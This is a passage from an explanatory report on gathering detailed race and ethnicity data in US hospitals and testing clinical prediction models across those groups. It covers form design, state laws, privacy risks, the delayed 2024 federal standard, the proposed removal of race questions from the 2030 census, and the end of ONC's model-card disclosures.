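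Asking some of the patients can make the estimates for the rest more reliable. If a hospital contacts a random sample of the patients its model missed and another of those it caught, it can compare their answers with the estimates and measure *e*₁ and *e*₂ instead of guessing them. The estimates don't help identify a detailed group such as Vietnamese patients, so the hospital has to ask everyone recorded as Asian.

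## How can finer data be collected, and what do the rules require?

A hospital can collect more detailed data by letting patients describe themselves, storing their full answers, and combining those answers into broad categories only for reports. The 2024 federal standard takes a similar approach, but the government has delayed it and is reconsidering it. The government has also proposed dropping race questions from the 2030 census. From December 28, 2026, the government will stop requiring developers of certified health record software to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools.

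### A form that keeps the patient's own answer

Suppose Mrs Pham's hospital asks its patients about race and ethnicity again, using a tablet in the waiting room. The first screen shows the seven broad categories of the 2024 federal standard, with the instruction to select all that apply. She ticks "Asian", and a second screen lists Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, with a box for writing in another group. She ticks "Vietnamese". A Hmong patient would type "Hmong" in the box. A patient with a Vietnamese mother and an Irish father could tick both "Asian" and "White" and would then see the detailed options for each.

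The second screen should appear automatically. At the Boston hospital that Movva and colleagues studied, 45% of Asian patients had only the broad label, although detailed ones were available. A hospital or clinic can also adapt the list to its patients, for example by adding a box for Cape Verdeans in Boston or for Hmong patients in California's Central Valley.

A clerk who has to ask aloud can follow OMB's instructions to federal interviewers, which are to go through the broad categories first, with a yes or no for each, and then ask about detailed groups within the ones the person chose. Clerks also need a short explanation of why the hospital is asking and a firm instruction not to guess. If a patient arrives unconscious, the clerk should enter "not yet asked" so that somebody asks later.

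Small changes in wording can affect how people answer. A federal working group recommended adding "Note, you may report more than one group" to the question, but in later tests the note made people less likely to choose several groups, so OMB left it out.

Patients should also be able to decline to answer. OMB doesn't let federal agencies offer a "prefer not to respond" box, because it wants answers to be as complete and consistent as possible, though answering is nearly always voluntary. A hospital has more reason to include the box, because it will see most of its patients again and needs to know who declined and who was never asked.

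The hospital then stores the answer exactly as given, along with the date and the version of the form. It also records who answered, because a parent's answer for a teenager, for example, may differ from the teenager's own. A program can convert the stored answer into whichever categories a report needs.

| Patient's answer | Report using the 2024 categories | Report using the 1997 categories |
|---|---|---|
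| Vietnamese | Asian | Asian, not Hispanic |
| Iranian | Middle Eastern or North African | White, not Hispanic |
| Mexican | Hispanic or Latino | Hispanic, race missing |
| Dominican and African American | Hispanic or Latino; Black or African American | Hispanic, Black |
| Prefers not to answer | Declined | Declined |

The hospital needs both conversions because the US format for exchanging records still uses the 1997 categories. If the program filled the Mexican patient's empty race field with "Other", it would repeat the error that left many Hispanic patients in the national COVID-19 database without a usable race. Recording the Vietnamese and Iranian patients as "Not Hispanic" is also an assumption, since they only left the Hispanic box empty.

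### States that require more detail

Oregon uses a similar design. A 2013 law led the state to adopt a common standard, known as REALD, for data on race, ethnicity, language and disability. On the REALD form, people first describe their identity in their own words, then tick as many detailed groups as apply. They can also answer that they don't know or don't want to say. In 2020, Oregon began requiring hospitals and other providers to collect these answers from patients at COVID-19 visits.

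Other states have focused on their own agencies' data. A 2016 California law, AB 1726, required the state's public health department to report separately on groups such as Hmong, Pakistani, Thai and Tongan people. A 2021 New York law requires state agencies to collect demographic data separately for different Asian and Pacific Islander groups. Neither law requires hospitals to change their own forms, but a hospital that adopts its state's list of groups can compare its patients with the state's figures.

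A longer list of options is not enough by itself to make race data accurate. In Michigan, the health system with 49 race options recorded race only slightly more accurately than the one with six. How staff ask the question probably matters at least as much as the number of options.

### Objections to finer data

Detailed tables can identify people. Hiding small numbers helps, but readers can sometimes work them out. Suppose a clinic reports that 52 of its Asian patients have hepatitis B, including 30 Chinese patients, 20 Filipino patients and "fewer than 10" Hmong patients. If those are the only groups, subtraction shows that there are two Hmong patients. To prevent this, the clinic would have to hide a second group's number or leave out the total. Comparing two reports a month apart can reveal the same kind of information if one patient joined the group in between.

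This is a reason to limit what a hospital publishes and who can open the detailed field, but the hospital's own analysts can still check a model's errors among Hmong patients.

Patients may fear that their records will be deliberately used against them, which is worse than an accidental disclosure. In 2025, the federal agency that runs Medicaid agreed to give immigration officers access to enrollees' personal data, including addresses and ethnicity. A hospital can't honestly promise that nobody will use its records this way. It can collect less of the riskiest information, for example by asking about ethnic group but not citizenship, and it can tell patients who will see their answers. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the protection depends on laws and officials that the hospital doesn't control. It is a good reason to make the question voluntary, but if the patients who are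 most afraid decline to answer, the hospital will know least about how well its models work for them.

The burden on clinics is easier to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the second screen takes 30 seconds, a hospital has 100,000 patients and its clerks cost $30 an hour. Patients would spend about 830 hours on the screen in total, and if clerks asked every patient the questions aloud, the extra time would cost about $25,000. Certified software can already store the detailed codes, but the hospital would also have to pay to change its forms, train staff and check that the new answers reach its other systems. The extra time is mostly a one-off, since patients only need to confirm their answers at later visits.

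Another objection is that adding categories makes race look biological. Splitting "Asian" could weaken that impression by showing how little the people in the category have in common, but it could also replace one stereotype with several. A doctor who reads that an equation overestimates risk for Chinese patients may conclude that their hearts are different, when the cause might be diet, income or treatment. OMB describes its categories as sociopolitical constructs that don't define race biologically or genetically. Consistent with this, a hospital can use the detailed groups to find a model's errors without automatically adding them to the model as inputs.

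New categories make it harder to compare results over time. The number of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020 (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in how it asked the question and processed the answers.

The same thing can happen to a model's results. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 White patients with a disease, and its model flags 780 of them (78%). The hospital then adds a Middle Eastern category, and 100 of these patients move to it. The model had flagged 50 of those 100.

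| | Patients with the disease | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, old form | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| White, new form | 900 | 730 | 81% |
| Middle Eastern, new form | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The model seems to have improved for White patients, though it hasn't changed. An analyst can recover the old figure by combining the two new groups, but only if everyone in the new group used to be recorded as White. If some were listed as "Other", the hospital has to ask a sample of patients both versions of the question and measure how their answers moved between categories.

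### The 2024 federal standard

OMB's 2024 revision of SPD 15 combined the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one. A person can choose one or more categories, and a Hispanic patient no longer has to choose a race as well. Agencies must also offer detailed options unless OMB grants an exemption.

| Broad category | Detailed boxes | Examples for the write-in box |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | None; people write in their answer | Navajo Nation, Aztec, Maya |
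| Asian | Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean, Japanese | Pakistani, Hmong, Afghan |
| Black or African American | African American, Jamaican, Haitian, Nigerian, Ethiopian, Somali | Trinidadian and Tobagonian, Ghanaian, Congolese |
| Hispanic or Latino | Mexican, Puerto Rican, Salvadoran, Cuban, Dominican, Guatemalan | Colombian, Honduran, Spaniard |
| Middle Eastern or North African | Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi, Israeli | Moroccan, Yemeni, Kurdish |
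| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian, Samoan, Chamorro, Tongan, Fijian, Marshallese | Chuukese, Palauan, Tahitian |
| White | English, German, Irish, Italian, Polish, Scottish | French, Swedish, Norwegian |

The main evidence for combining race and ethnicity in a single question came from the Census Bureau. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. The bureau had tested alternatives in 2015 on a national sample of 1.2 million homes, and reinterviewed about 75,000 of them to find out how people preferred to identify. The combined question greatly reduced the number of Hispanic people who chose "Some Other Race".

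Critics worried that Black Hispanic people would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined question and drop out of counts of the Black population. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the size of the Afro-Latino population between the two formats. But in later interviews with people who had previously identified as both Hispanic and Black, about half chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question. OMB made this a priority for further research. If a hospital switches to the combined question, a model's results for Black patients could change because some patients would no longer be counted in that group.

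OMB chose the largest US populations for the detailed boxes, partly because small samples often prevent agencies from publishing a group's results. This helps with statistics but leaves out some of the groups we know least about. Some commenters asked OMB to include Armenians in the Middle Eastern category, but most people who identified as Armenian in the 2015 test didn't select that category. The Armenian patients in Los Angeles, who visited the emergency room unusually often, would have to write in their ethnicity to be identified as Armenian in the data.

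"Asian" also remains a single reporting category, although some commenters asked for separate South Asian and Southeast Asian ones. An agency has to collect the detail, but if the detailed groups are too small, it can publish a single result for "Asian". Agencies can ask OMB for an exemption if the cost or the privacy risk outweighs the benefit, and they don't have to collect detail when an observer judges someone's race by sight.

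The standard binds federal agencies. It affects hospitals indirectly, when a federal programme changes a form they must fill in or the categories they must report.

### Delays and a possible reversal

OMB's 2024 standard is still in effect, and new federal data collections have had to follow it since March 28, 2024. But OMB has postponed all other deadlines.

| | Original deadline | Current deadline |
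|---|---|---|
| Agencies' plans for adopting the standard | September 28, 2025 | March 28, 2027 |
| Existing data collections comply | March 28, 2029 | September 28, 2029 |

OMB postponed the plans twice, most recently by a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), a summary for members of Congress, still gives the older compliance date.

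The standard may not last until then. An official said in 2025 that the administration was reconsidering the 2024 changes, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The first Trump administration stalled an earlier attempt to revise the categories before the 2020 census.

The 2027 American Community Survey was to be the first large test of the new question. In December 2025, the Census Bureau proposed using the combined question there, but its May 2026 follow-up notice didn't include the change, as The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) pointed out. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reported that the bureau had abandoned the plan. The League of Women Voters urged the bureau to go ahead, arguing that its own research supported the new question.

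If the survey keeps the old questions, a hospital that records "Middle Eastern or North African" will have no national count based on the same form, but it can still use the category to test its models. Because it stores detailed answers, it can also adapt to whatever the government decides. For example, it can count an Iranian patient as Middle Eastern in one report and White in another without asking the patient again.

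### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed barring questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form. The rule would also exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

The bureau argues that the Constitution requires a census only to distribute those seats, and that this process should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". It also says a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, and existing government records could replace some questions. Contreras notes the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts by race without asking people.

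The public sent in nearly 150,000 comments by the November 2 deadline, and most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Among House members, 153 Democrats wrote against it and 45 Republicans wrote in favour. An outside analysis of 52,424 comments published by mid-October found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole and 88% discussed the removal of the race questions. The comments come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and many of them may have objected mainly to the rules on noncitizens.

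Opponents say dropping the questions would let the government, rather than people themselves, decide what race they are. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, argued that the whole proposal would worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. The bureau's case for a shorter form is reasonable, but a higher response rate wouldn't make up for the lost information if the bureau has no good substitute.

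The bureau had not announced a final rule by late November. It must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions a year later, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal.

### What health data would lose

The American Community Survey could still ask about race. But it samples households and isn't designed to count the population, according to the census consultant Lowenthal, quoted in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026). The Census Bureau adjusts the survey's results to match population figures based on the census. Without a census count by race, the bureau would find it harder to notice and correct for the survey reaching too few people in one group.

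Disease and death rates would become inaccurate first. Suppose 100 people in a population of 50,000 die of a disease in a year, a rate of 200 per 100,000. If the survey underestimated the population at 40,000, the calculated rate would be 250 per 100,000, which is 25% too high. Health officials might then try to explain an increase that had not occurred.

The census is also one of the few sources researchers can use to check health records. Ouyang and colleagues used census and survey answers to show how often clinics had recorded the wrong race. If the bureau filled in race from government records instead, and some of those came from health programmes, a similar study would partly compare health records with themselves.

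Estimates of race from surnames and addresses would become less accurate too. In the earlier example, Ms Lee had a 67% probability of being Black and a 22% probability of being Asian. Suppose that since the last census, the Asian share of her neighbourhood has risen from 3% to 12% and the Black share has fallen from 36% to 18%. The same formula now gives a 67% probability that she is Asian and 25% that she is Black. An analyst who had only the old census would wrongly conclude that she was most likely Black. The survey could supply newer figures, though its estimates for a single neighbourhood come from few households.

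The loss would not affect a model's sensitivity among a hospital's own Vietnamese patients, because that depends only on the hospital's records. The loss would make good collection by hospitals more important, since there would be fewer ways to fix a missing or incorrect entry later.

### What developers had to disclose about predictive tools

Even a hospital with excellent data needs to know how a model was built. ONC's HTI-1 rule, which also added the gender fields to certified software, required developers to supply this information from the start of 2025. It covered predictive tools that came with certified software, such as sepsis alerts or readmission risk scores. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC called these disclosures the "AI model card".

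The card had 31 entries, or "source attributes", including the tool's purpose, known risks, funding source, training data and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheets* (2023), the rule covered both the use of demographic data and the data for training and testing. Developers also had to report on the tool's fairness, but the rule didn't specify which groups to compare or which measure to use. A developer could therefore comply by comparing a few broad categories, even if the tool worked badly for Filipino patients.

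ONC's final HTI-5 rule removes the model card, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says the rule also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of the tools these cards describe.

ONC gave three reasons for the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic: clinicians rarely opened the cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and monitor software.

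The critics have the better argument. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy a model has time to study how it was trained, even if a doctor treating a patient does not. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. ONC may still be right that the cards cost more than they were worth, since a card with results only for broad categories would not have shown many of the errors that finer groups reveal.

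Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 entries into their purchase contracts and ask for an update whenever the developer changes the model. A hospital could also ask for the number of cases and a confidence interval for each detailed group. Many developers won't have these results, because their own test data don't divide "Asian" into detailed groups. The hospital would then have to do the test itself, and a small clinic may not have enough patients or staff to do so.

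### The duty not to discriminate

The remaining federal rule concerns patient care decision support tools and comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to comply since May 2025. It covers any tool that uses a protected trait as an input, which includes most clinical models because most use age or sex. PREVENT, for example, leaves out race but uses both age and sex.

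The rule protects patients from discrimination based on national origin as well as race. A hospital that has tested its model only on "Asian" patients as a single group can't tell whether the model disadvantages Filipino or Vietnamese patients, whom the rule also protects. The rule doesn't explicitly require hospitals to collect more detailed categories, and what counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on a hospital's resources.

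The end of the model cards makes the duty harder to meet, because the hospital, rather than the developer, has to find out which inputs a tool uses, and the card was an easy place to look. Enforcement may also weaken now that the health department has dropped disparate impact under Title VI, because when a model misses more cases in one group, usually nobody intended it.

### Recommendations for health datasets

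STANDING Together, an international project on bias in medical AI, offers more specific guidance than these rules. In December 2024 it published 29 voluntary recommendations, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop the recommendations.

Dataset creators should document who is in the data, who is missing and how they assigned each patient to a group. For race, this would mean stating whether patients chose their own category, which options they had and whether anyone merged categories later. A researcher who received Mrs Pham's record as "Asian" could then find out whether the hospital had offered her "Vietnamese" as an option.

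Before testing a model, users should decide which groups it might fail, based on its purpose and setting, and then report its performance in those groups. They should explain any limits in the data. If a dataset can't separate the groups that matter, the developer should say so, rather than present a good result for a broad category as evidence that the model works for everyone in it.

This suits the problem better than a fixed national list, because the groups at risk differ between models. But it lets developers choose the groups, and they have an incentive to pick ones for which their model does well. A hospital can reduce that risk by naming the groups itself before it sees any results and asking the developer to test those.
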